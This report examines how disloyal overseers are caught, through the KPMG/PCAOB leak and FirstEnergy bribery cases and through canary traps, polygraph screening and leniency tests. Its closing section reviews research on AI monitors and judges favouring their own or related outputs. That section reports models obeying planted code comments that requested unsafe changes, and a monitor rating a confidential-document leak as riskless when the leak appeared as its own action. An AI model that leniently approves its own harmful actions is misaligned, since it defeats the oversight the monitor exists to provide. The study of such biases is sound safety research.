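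In early 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list and then a list of 47 audits. Sweet asked what to do with the second list, and Middendorf replied that the information was "too good not to use". These audits were still under way, so KPMG could do much more to improve them. But to use the list, Sweet had to warn the partners in charge, and his warning made one of them suspect that KPMG had confidential PCAOB information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation.

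The leaks had gone on for almost two years when they came to light because someone at the firm that benefited became suspicious. Leaked plans are useless until somebody acts on them, and asking more people to act makes it more likely that someone will object.

KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Prosecutors charged all six people. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada were convicted of wire fraud at trial in 2019 but acquitted of conspiring to defraud the SEC.

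None of those convictions survives. The wire fraud charges required the leaked information to be property. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of a planned regulation was not government property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either. The prosecutors dismissed the charges against Middendorf and Wada.

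The other four also had their convictions thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served an eight-month sentence. The judge also threw out her conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, reasoning that pleading guilty should not leave her worse off than her co-defendants. The property question did not affect KPMG's own admissions.

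The PCAOB case is better described as disloyalty inside a working agency than as capture. KPMG's staff sought an advantage and got one, but the PCAOB did not soften its standards, and it inspected the firm again once it found out.

### FirstEnergy's payment to Sam Randazzo

The allegations in Ohio concern Sam Randazzo, who chaired the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulates electricity companies, from April 2019 to November 2020. On 2 January 2019, about a month before his selection was announced, FirstEnergy wired $4,333,333 to a company he owned. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges and died by suicide in April 2024, before any court had decided whether he had taken a bribe.

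In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), FirstEnergy itself admitted paying the $4.3 million so that "Public Official B" would use his position as chairman to further its interests. The agreement does not name this official, but the Ohio Attorney General's *Motion for Leave and Second Amended Complaint* identifies him as Randazzo. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors put a charge on hold and may drop it if the company keeps to the terms. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty.

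According to FirstEnergy, Randazzo had a consulting agreement with the company from 2013, well before his appointment. He was also general counsel to a group of large industrial energy users, who often opposed FirstEnergy before the commission. FirstEnergy says it increased his payments in 2015 in exchange for the group dropping its opposition in a case.

In December 2018, two FirstEnergy executives visited Randazzo at home and discussed his remaining payments and the vacant position of chair. He then texted them the amounts due each year until 2024 and said he would accept the job if the new governor's team asked. FirstEnergy paid the whole sum a few weeks later, although it had no legal obligation to do so at that time.

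FirstEnergy's main priority was a state law to rescue two nuclear plants, and the company admitted that it had wanted the chairman's help in drafting the law. It was also worried about a review of its prices due in 2024, which it privately expected to reduce its revenue by $150 million a year, Signal Akron reports. That is about $75 for each of its two million customers, roughly the imbalance Stigler described. On 15 November 2019 an executive told a colleague that the chairman had promised to deal with the issue the following Thursday. That Thursday the commission cancelled the review requirement.

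Randazzo was only one of five commissioners, but witnesses at a 2026 trial described how he used his position as chairman to influence the commission's work outside the vote. Greg Price, a senior administrative law judge at the commission, testified that Randazzo had pressed him to drop the 2024 review, though no party had asked for this. Price thought this was improper and raised it with the commission's legal director, but eventually gave in. The consultant who had examined the grid money testified that he deleted a recommendation from his draft report at Randazzo's request.

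Some people at the commission seem to have doubted Randazzo's loyalty. In a March 2020 text shown to the jury, Chuck Jones, then FirstEnergy's chief executive, wrote of talk in the commission's halls about Randazzo: "does he work there or work for us". Such talk is weak evidence on its own, because a chairman who sincerely favoured the company might have provoked it too.

Randazzo denied any such allegiance. In a 2021 statement, he said he had carried out his duties "conscientiously, lawfully" and with the aim of balancing competing interests, according to The Vindicator's *FirstEnergy to pay $230M fine* (2021).

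### The defence and the unfinished prosecutions

Jones and Michael Dowling, FirstEnergy's former senior vice president, were tried in 2026, and both deny wrongdoing. They argued that the money was a settlement owed to Randazzo's industrial clients and that Randazzo stole it. Their lawyers also said that Randazzo was not a public official when FirstEnergy paid him (WYSU, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*, 2026). Jones's lawyer told the jury that the payment went through normal corporate channels and that nobody hid it, according to Insurance Journal.

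FirstEnergy's admissions do not prove the case against the two executives, because the company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts to avoid prosecution and neither man was a party to the agreement. Other evidence is ambiguous. The money went to a company of Randazzo's that had no employees, and the chairman of the industrial group testified that he had never heard of the company. This is consistent with a bribe, but also with Randazzo stealing from his clients. Randazzo later described the money to Ohio's ethics commission as a "final payment for consulting services", which supports neither a settlement nor, by itself, a bribe.

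Evidence about what the executives knew is more useful, but it conflicts. FirstEnergy's former chief ethics officer, Ebony Yeboah-Amankwah, testified that she had advised against paying, but under questioning by Jones's lawyer she agreed that she had not seen a problem, according to Canary Media's *Ohio corruption trial traces tactics to prop up nuclear and coal plants*. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that Jon Husted, then the incoming lieutenant governor, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to become chairman at the time of the payment. If so, the money is harder to see as payment for Randazzo's favours as chairman.

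Both sides agree that FirstEnergy's money reached Randazzo's company, but they disagree about what it was for. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing, has said that Randazzo did not disclose the consulting arrangement to him. State ethics officials testified that Randazzo should have declared the income. The public therefore lacked information it needed about the chairman's ties, whether or not the payment was a bribe.

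Part of the relationship had been visible from the start, because a January 2019 filing in the bankruptcy of a FirstEnergy subsidiary showed payments to Randazzo's company. The executives feared he would have to withdraw, but the council that nominates commissioners put him forward anyway. Dave Anderson, an advocacy journalist, found the connection in the bankruptcy records and wrote about it, but he estimated it was worth only a few thousand dollars.

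A wider investigation brought the full sum to light. In July 2020 the FBI arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, over a FirstEnergy-funded scheme to pass the law that rescued the nuclear plants. A jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. FBI agents searched Randazzo's home in November 2020, and FirstEnergy disclosed the payment in a securities filing on 19 November. Randazzo resigned two days later.

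The jury in the trial of Jones and Dowling could not agree after more than eight days, and the judge declared a mistrial on 31 March 2026. Dave Yost, then Ohio's attorney general, said that ten of the 12 jurors had favoured conviction, according to News From The States. A grand jury indicted the two men again in June. The Ohio Attorney General's *Former FirstEnergy Executives Reindicted on Public Corruption Charges* (2026) lists 22 felony counts. Eight are against Jones and 19 are against Dowling, including five that name both men. The charges include bribery, conspiracy and engaging in a pattern of corrupt activity.

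Smyth (2026) reports in *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* that Dowling's lawyers objected that the new indictment relied on material the judge had excluded from the trial. Both men had also asked the judge to acquit them on the evidence from the first trial. In July, Yost's successor, Andy Wilson, expected the retrial to begin in the autumn, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). A separate federal case against them, filed in January 2025, appeared to be waiting for the state retrial.

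The commission has meanwhile acted against the company its former chairman regulated. In November 2025 it ruled that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities had broken state law and the commission's orders, and imposed $250 million in penalties and restitution. A settlement it approved in January 2026 returns about $280 million to customers, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers* (2026).

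## Can disclosure rules and screening find a disloyal overseer?

Ohio ethics officials testified that Sam Randazzo should have declared his consulting income, and Church & Dwight's board asked James Craigie every year about his relationships with management. Both systems relied on the person with the tie to report it. An organisation can also look for undisclosed ties itself by checking declarations against payment records, giving its staff polygraph tests, planting information and watching where it turns up, or looking for a pattern in an overseer's decisions. These methods catch different people, and a careful traitor could get past most of them.

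### How much do people leave off their declarations?

The best evidence comes from medicine, because some countries publish what drug companies pay doctors. Open Payments, a US government database, records payments and gifts worth more than $10. Researchers have compared these records with the declarations of doctors who write clinical guidelines, which advise other doctors on treatment. These doctors advise rather than oversee, but patients rely on their independence much as they rely on an overseer's.

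Mooghali, Glick and colleagues (2023), in *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors*, checked 270 authors of guidelines published in 2020. According to Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, 101 of them (37%) had declared no ties although companies had paid them. Only four of those with ties declared them accurately. In eye care, Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, found payments to 81 of the 149 guideline authors who had declared nothing.

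Some groups do better at disclosure. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* found only one undeclared research payment above $10,000 among the 25 people who wrote the 2021 American diabetes guidelines, although only 15 of them were eligible for the database search.

A low overall rate of nondisclosure can be misleading, though, because it includes people with nothing to disclose. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, which covers surgeons' meetings in 2023 and 2024, reports that 82 of 683 authors (12%) had a significant tie and declared nothing. But only 165 of the authors had a significant tie, so about half of those who had one declared nothing.

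*Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool* (Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a long list of undeclared interests can contain very few that matter. It describes an audit of the 48 members of a panel that wrote COVID-19 guidance for NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. The members had declared 126 interests, and a search of public sources such as research databases, LinkedIn and the company register found 280 more. Only 75 of these seemed relevant, and seven would have excluded a member from decisions. All seven concerned academic work, not money from industry. The auditors had all worked for or advised NICE, so they may have judged the omissions generously.

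Weak rules explain other omissions. In Denmark, *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) found that 135 of 254 guideline authors had ties to drug companies, yet only one of 45 guidelines disclosed any. The law already required these doctors to list such ties on a public register, so they were not keeping them secret. Six of the 14 medical societies had manuals for writing guidelines, but none of the manuals had a policy on conflicts of interest.

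*Conflict of Interest Reporting by Authors* (Kesselheim, Wang and colleagues, 2012) provides the strongest hint of deliberate concealment. It studied 39 doctors and scientists whom whistleblowers had named as paid helpers in illegal drug marketing. Only 15% of the group's 404 related articles adequately disclosed the tie, and 22 of the 39 never disclosed it adequately. However, most of the allegations had not been tested in court, so some of the payments may never have happened. Four of the six most prolific authors disclosed the tie in about a third of their articles. Someone hiding the tie would not disclose it that often, so carelessness or differing journal rules seem more likely in those four cases.

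### Does declaring a tie make advice safer?

A truthful declaration helps only if people respond to it sensibly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure could leave people with worse advice. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 student participants were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and some of them had to include a note disclosing this with their advice.

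| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, and estimators made larger errors. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for estimators discounting their advice, or may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

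The jars were an awkward test because students generally undervalued the coins, which were worth $18.16 on average. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved an estimate closer to the truth, which may be why the hidden conflict seems to have done no harm. This also helps explain why the average estimate under disclosure was almost perfect even though individual estimates were worse, since high and low errors cancelled out. Estimators earned less under disclosure, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

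A second experiment used house prices, which people estimated more accurately, and kept 261 participants in fixed pairs or small groups so that advisers could build a reputation. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. Cain reports that this time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. Disclosure therefore had a benefit, even though the advice was worse.

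Later experiments give mixed results on how common the problem is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three sets of experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first.

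Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside that range was a lie, and later feedback to clients often exposed it. In another, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever a client asked it to. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that it is the right one.

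This is a strong objection when the bias is unintentional. The more favourable experiments involved deliberate deception, like that of a disloyal overseer, but their participants could tell when an adviser had lied, and an official principal usually can't. Declaring a tie protects the official principal mainly when someone acts on the declaration, for example by giving the case to another overseer.

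### Carelessness, concealment and false declarations

A doctor who forgets to declare a speaking fee is usually willing to declare it, so a reminder, a clearer question or a check against payment records will often fix the omission. NICE has since changed its policy to require members to declare all potentially relevant paid work.

An overseer who is hiding a tie has to weigh the cost of telling the truth against the risk of lying. Suppose declaring the tie would cost the overseer a position worth V. If a lie came to light, the overseer would lose the position and also pay a penalty worth F. Lying pays when the chance of discovery is below

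V ÷ (V + F).

If the penalty for lying is three times as bad as losing the position, a disloyal overseer is better off lying whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. The chance may be much higher than that for a payment in a public database, but close to zero for cash, a friendship or a political commitment. Checks against payment records therefore mostly catch people who were careless or did not know the records existed. They also give a hidden principal a reason to reward the overseer in other ways.

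Even a disclosure rule that fails to reveal a tie can help prosecutors later, because a false answer is easier to prove than a biased decision. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government, even if nobody relied on it. An honest mistake is not a crime under this law, so prosecutors have a stronger case when the question was hard to misunderstand. "Have you travelled with any executive of this company in the past year?" is clearer than a question about "any other relationship". But a false answer proves only that the person hid a tie, which people may do out of embarrassment as well as disloyalty.

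### Why most people who fail a screening test are loyal

Screening tests everyone in a group without waiting for a specific suspicion. Its results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of the group that is disloyal before anyone takes the test. Let b be the base rate, s the share of disloyal people who fail the test and f the share of loyal people who fail it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who fails is disloyal:

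P(disloyal, given a failed test) = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)].

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which ten of 10,000 government employees are spies. A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen spy has a 90% chance of looking more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The council did not expect a real polygraph to be that accurate. An agency can set the test to fail many people or only a few.

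| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The figures add up. In the sensitive setting, 1,598 of 9,990 loyal employees is a false-positive rate of 16%, and Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.001 ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) = 0.005.

A standard model in which both groups' scores follow bell curves also closely matches both rows of the table. It gives a false-positive rate of 16.6% in the sensitive setting and two spies caught in the strict one.

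A spy is five times as likely to fail the test as a loyal employee, but loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. For half of those who fail to be spies, the test would have to catch the same eight spies while wrongly failing only eight loyal employees, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

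The same test is more useful in a smaller group, which is one reason a tip can be more useful than years of routine screening. Suppose a source reveals that one of the 20 people who knew about a lost operation is a spy. At the sensitive setting, the test would have an 80% chance of catching the spy and would also fail about three of the 19 loyal people, so anyone who failed would have roughly a one in five chance of being the spy. That is too weak to justify an accusation, but it could help investigators decide whom to look at first.

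Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the example. The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. An examiner investigating an incident can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether a person has ever revealed secrets, and two employees with the same minor lapse may understand that question differently. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) quotes the committee's chair as saying that national security is "too important to be left to such a blunt instrument".

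Polygraphs may still deter spies and prompt confessions, because people who think they work have reason to fear them. The council found plenty of anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence of this benefit. It also found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that people believe in. Officials who trust polygraphs may relax other precautions once someone has passed.

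### Would testing people again help?

Repeating a test would remove most false positives if each result were independent. Requiring two failures in the sensitive setting would then leave an average of 6.4 spies and about 256 loyal employees under suspicion. Requiring three would leave about five spies and 41 loyal employees, so one in nine suspects would be a spy.

But the same person brings the same habits to every test. The spy Aldrich Ames passed twice, five years apart. An anxious but loyal employee may fail each time, while a spy who has learned to control the responses the machine measures may pass each time. In the extreme case, a second round would flag the same eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. An official who treated the results as independent would think a spy had only a 4% chance of passing twice, when the true chance would still be 20%.

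Repeating the test could still correct accidental errors, such as those caused by a bad examiner or a poor night's sleep. A different kind of evidence is likely to help more, because staying calm during questions doesn't help a spy change bank records. The National Research Council thought combining methods was promising in theory, but it found no serious studies of such combinations. Doctors can often follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but the council knew of no such test for spies.

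### How a canary trap identifies a leaker

In a canary trap, investigators give suspects different versions of the same information. If one version reaches an outsider, they can check which suspect was given it. The simplest trap uses a unique version for every suspect, but that can take a lot of work and the differences may become obvious. Investigators can instead use several documents with two versions each, giving each suspect a different combination.

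With four documents, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, enough to give each of 16 suspects a different one:

| Suspect | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | B |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 16 | B | B | B | B |

Each leaked document halves the list of suspects. If version A of the first document leaks, only suspects 1 to 8 could have leaked it. The second document reduces the list to four, the third to two and the fourth to one. If the leaker passes on only two of the documents, four suspects remain.

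The method assumes a single leaker. Suppose suspect 1 leaks the first and third documents while suspect 16 leaks the second and fourth. Investigators would see A, B, A, B, the combination they gave suspect 6, who is innocent. Extra documents give some protection against incomplete leaks. With seven, investigators can arrange the versions so that any two suspects get different versions of at least three documents. Any five documents from a single leaker will then match only one suspect. Even then, an assistant or a hacker may have taken the documents from that suspect.

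The differences also have to remain detectable however the information is leaked. Jeffrey Wada read the names of KPMG clients to Cynthia Holder over the phone, so small differences in spelling or spacing would have been useless. A different set of client names would still have been detectable. Changing the content of working documents is risky, however, because honest colleagues may act on the false parts.

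Investigators must also be able to see what the hidden principal received, which is easy if a newspaper prints it and very hard if a foreign intelligence service files it away. If they can't see it, they may still be able to watch how the recipient acts on it. If each suspect sees a different false inspection date, a company's sudden clean-up before one of those dates would point to the leaker. The false entries that investigators planted in the Navy bribery case produced this kind of response from Leonard Francis, but a single false story that many people can read reveals a leak without identifying the leaker.

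### Testing for leniency towards one party

An overseer who only votes to clear the hidden principal will never trigger a canary trap. A leniency test instead compares how often the overseer clears one party with how often they clear other parties in similar cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners made this kind of comparison on a very large scale.

The number of cases required depends mostly on how lenient the overseer is. Let p be the normal clearance rate, q the rate for the favoured party, and n the number of cases needed in each group. A standard approximation is

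n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that an honest overseer would show a difference this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. If an overseer normally clears 60% of cases, the test needs roughly these numbers:

| Clearance rate for the favoured party | Cases needed in each group |
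|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 80% | 79 |
| 70% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,470 |

Blatant favouritism therefore shows up fairly quickly, but slight favouritism may take longer than an overseer's career to detect. The approximation is rough for small groups, and a more exact test would need a few more than 29 cases.

Fewer cases can be enough if investigators already know the normal rate well. An honest overseer who clears 60% of cases has a 4.7% chance of clearing six in a row, so six clearances for one company would be suspicious if investigators had named that company in advance. If they instead searched 20 companies with six cases each, they would have about a 62% chance of finding at least one with six clearances, even if the overseer was honest.

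Base rates matter here too. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 overseers, ten of whom strongly favour a known party. At 80% power, the test would catch about eight of them. About 25 of the 990 honest overseers would also look significantly lenient by chance, so only about a quarter of those flagged would be disloyal. That share is far higher than in the polygraph example, but the agency would still need to investigate further before accusing anyone.

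Matching the cases is the hardest part. A company may deserve more clearances because it has better safety equipment, or because it hires lawyers who fix problems before an inspection. Investigators can ask other reviewers to judge the same files without knowing which company each one concerns. Investigators also need records of dropped cases, which the study of SEC lawyers lacked. Researchers testing an AI overseer can avoid the matching problem by giving it identical cases with the names swapped.

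### Which tests suit which overseer?

The best choice depends on how many decisions the overseer makes and what the overseer knows about the test.

| Method | Few cases | Overseer knows the method | Disloyal only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and record checks | Useful | Can avoid ties that leave records | Useful if the tie left a record |
| Polygraph | Possible, with many false positives | Countermeasures may work | Unreliable |
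| Canary trap | Useful if the overseer leaks | May stop leaking or disguise the source | Works only if the leak carries a unique version |
| Leniency test | Weak unless the favour is extreme | Can spread leniency around | Almost useless |

Record checks are the best starting point for an overseer who decides few cases, such as a company director, because they don't depend on a pattern of decisions. If investigators suspect a leak, a canary trap can help. Each suspect receives a unique version of a document, so one leaked copy is enough to identify the source.

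Knowing about the test helps some overseers more than others. One who knows about a canary trap can compare copies with a colleague or pass on only a vague summary. Either makes the leak harder to trace but may also make it less useful to the hidden principal. An overseer who knows about a leniency test can hide favouritism by clearing more of everyone else's cases. If the favoured party's clearance rate is 90% and the overseer raises everyone else's from 60% to 85%, the number of cases needed in each group to detect the difference rises from 29 to about 680. But the overseer will then look much more lenient than colleagues, so investigators should compare overseers with one another, as well as each overseer's treatment of different parties.

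The hardest disloyal overseer to catch is a planted spy who works honestly for years and betrays a single case. A leniency test has no pattern to find, and a canary trap works only if investigators marked the document the spy leaked. A polygraph might flag the spy, but also hundreds of loyal colleagues. Investigators have a better chance with evidence from outside the overseer's decisions, such as an unexplained payment, a log of file searches or a report from someone who knows about the tie.

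## Do AI monitors favour some parties without anyone intending it?

An AI monitor has no bank records to check, but researchers can collect thousands of its decisions. Their experiments show that models favour some parties without anyone planning it, though less than early studies suggested.

Typically, an AI agent proposes an action, such as a change to a program, and a monitor model rates how risky or correct it is. The system then carries out the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Much of the evidence comes from models that grade or compare answers, which researchers call judges.

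The monitor is often the same model as the agent. Coding assistants, for instance, review the code they write. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Attribution Bias* that monitoring by asking the agent a follow-up question is simple to set up, and that it costs less because the system can reuse computation it has already done on the conversation. Developers presumably also find it easiest to use their own models. In medicine, OpenAI's models are the ones most often used as judges to compare AI systems, according to a review cited by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

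### Do monitors go easy on their own actions?

Khullar and colleagues tested whether ten models rated the same action differently depending on where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own earlier message, or the model produced the action and rated it in a single message. A model has a self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the action is its own.

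In one test, the models wrote fixes for faults in real software. When a model rated its fix in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen broken one. The National Research Council used the same kind of accuracy index for polygraphs. The chance fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous message and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same message. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken code.

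In another test, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that posed as notes from the maintainers and asked for unsafe changes. They kept the cases in which the model obeyed, then asked it whether to approve the result. In one version, the model was five times as likely to approve a change that appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

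Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically changing average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on where the action appeared and was usually strongest when the model had produced it. Having the model reason more before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer could easily miss this bias, because people often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that the monitor didn't write. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code, its accuracy stayed at 99% even when the conversation implied that the code was its own. The developer can easily remedy the bias by moving the action to a new conversation before asking for a rating. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long real projects is unknown.

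### How much self-preference is really uncertainty?

Starting a new conversation does not remove self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. Researchers therefore began to look only at cases where the judging model's own answer was worse than a competing answer, according to an answer key or a panel of other models.

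Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with that approach too. A model that answered a question badly probably finds the question hard, so it may also be unsure which answer is better. A judge that guesses will pick its own worse answer half the time without favouring itself at all. Their control works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
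2. Find another model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the rival's.
3. Ask the judge to compare that model's answer with the same rival answer, and record the probability that it votes for the worse one.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over many questions.

Both comparisons are equally beyond the judge's ability, but only one includes its own answer. Any excess is therefore better evidence of self-preference. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column of votes calculated by subtraction.

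| Judge and task | Questions | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 99 | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
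| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Gemma voted for its own bad answers 42.7% of the time, but it voted for other models' bad answers almost as often, so the 42.7% is not strong evidence of self-preference. GPT-4 judged its own bad summaries more harshly than other models'.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

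The remaining tenth is an average over very different models, so it understates the problem for some of them. Qwen 2.5 models showed self-preference on several tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. The bias also persisted more on translation, truthfulness and following instructions than on mathematics. Developers would probably choose a large model as a monitor, which makes the average less reassuring than it looks. However, the figures for the largest models come from few questions.

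The control has its own weakness, because two answers can both be worse than a rival's without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter ways of matching the answers, including one that required the same wrong answer, and got similar results with more statistical noise.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured how much AI judges favour their own answers. They compared only answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, more capable judges were not reliably less biased and were sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

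### Does hiding the model's name help?

Ansari and colleagues studied eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven models gave it.

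Every model ranked its own answers better than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B.

Uncertainty could explain the small Qwen figure. The other judges put that model's answers at about 7.0, and a judge that ranked at random would put them at 4.5 on average, so even slightly erratic judging would look like self-preference. Uncertainty cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already put Sol's answers near the middle, where random ranking would also put them.

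The researchers then repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with the models' names showing. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places, or about 8%, so hiding the names had not reduced bias in this test. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the bias either, which was 1.26 places in a sample of 100 questions.

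Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers depends heavily on how the bias is measured. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, which on its own would suggest that it underrates them. But it marked competing answers down even more, so it still ranked its own above 94% of them.

The study does not show which judges were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol might have detected merits that the other judges missed. That seems unlikely to explain why all eight models favoured their own answers, but it could explain part of any one model's gap.

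### Do judges favour their own family?

If style drives the preference, a judge should also favour closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of older models that anyone can download: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. The study collected 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, only those of another model in its family.

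The obvious calculation compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This made Qwen look very biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family:

| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
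|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. As in the medical study, guessing might explain the result for Yi, the weakest family, because a judge that guessed would give it 50% support. Guessing cannot explain the other three results, because it would not raise support above 50%. The pattern also remained when the researchers controlled for human opinions of the answers, although the two people whose labels they used agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

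Familiarity seems to be part of the cause of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, and on average the judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per piece that they gave other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the statistical link between family and support shrank by 61%. This fits with the small effect of names in the medical study, but it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

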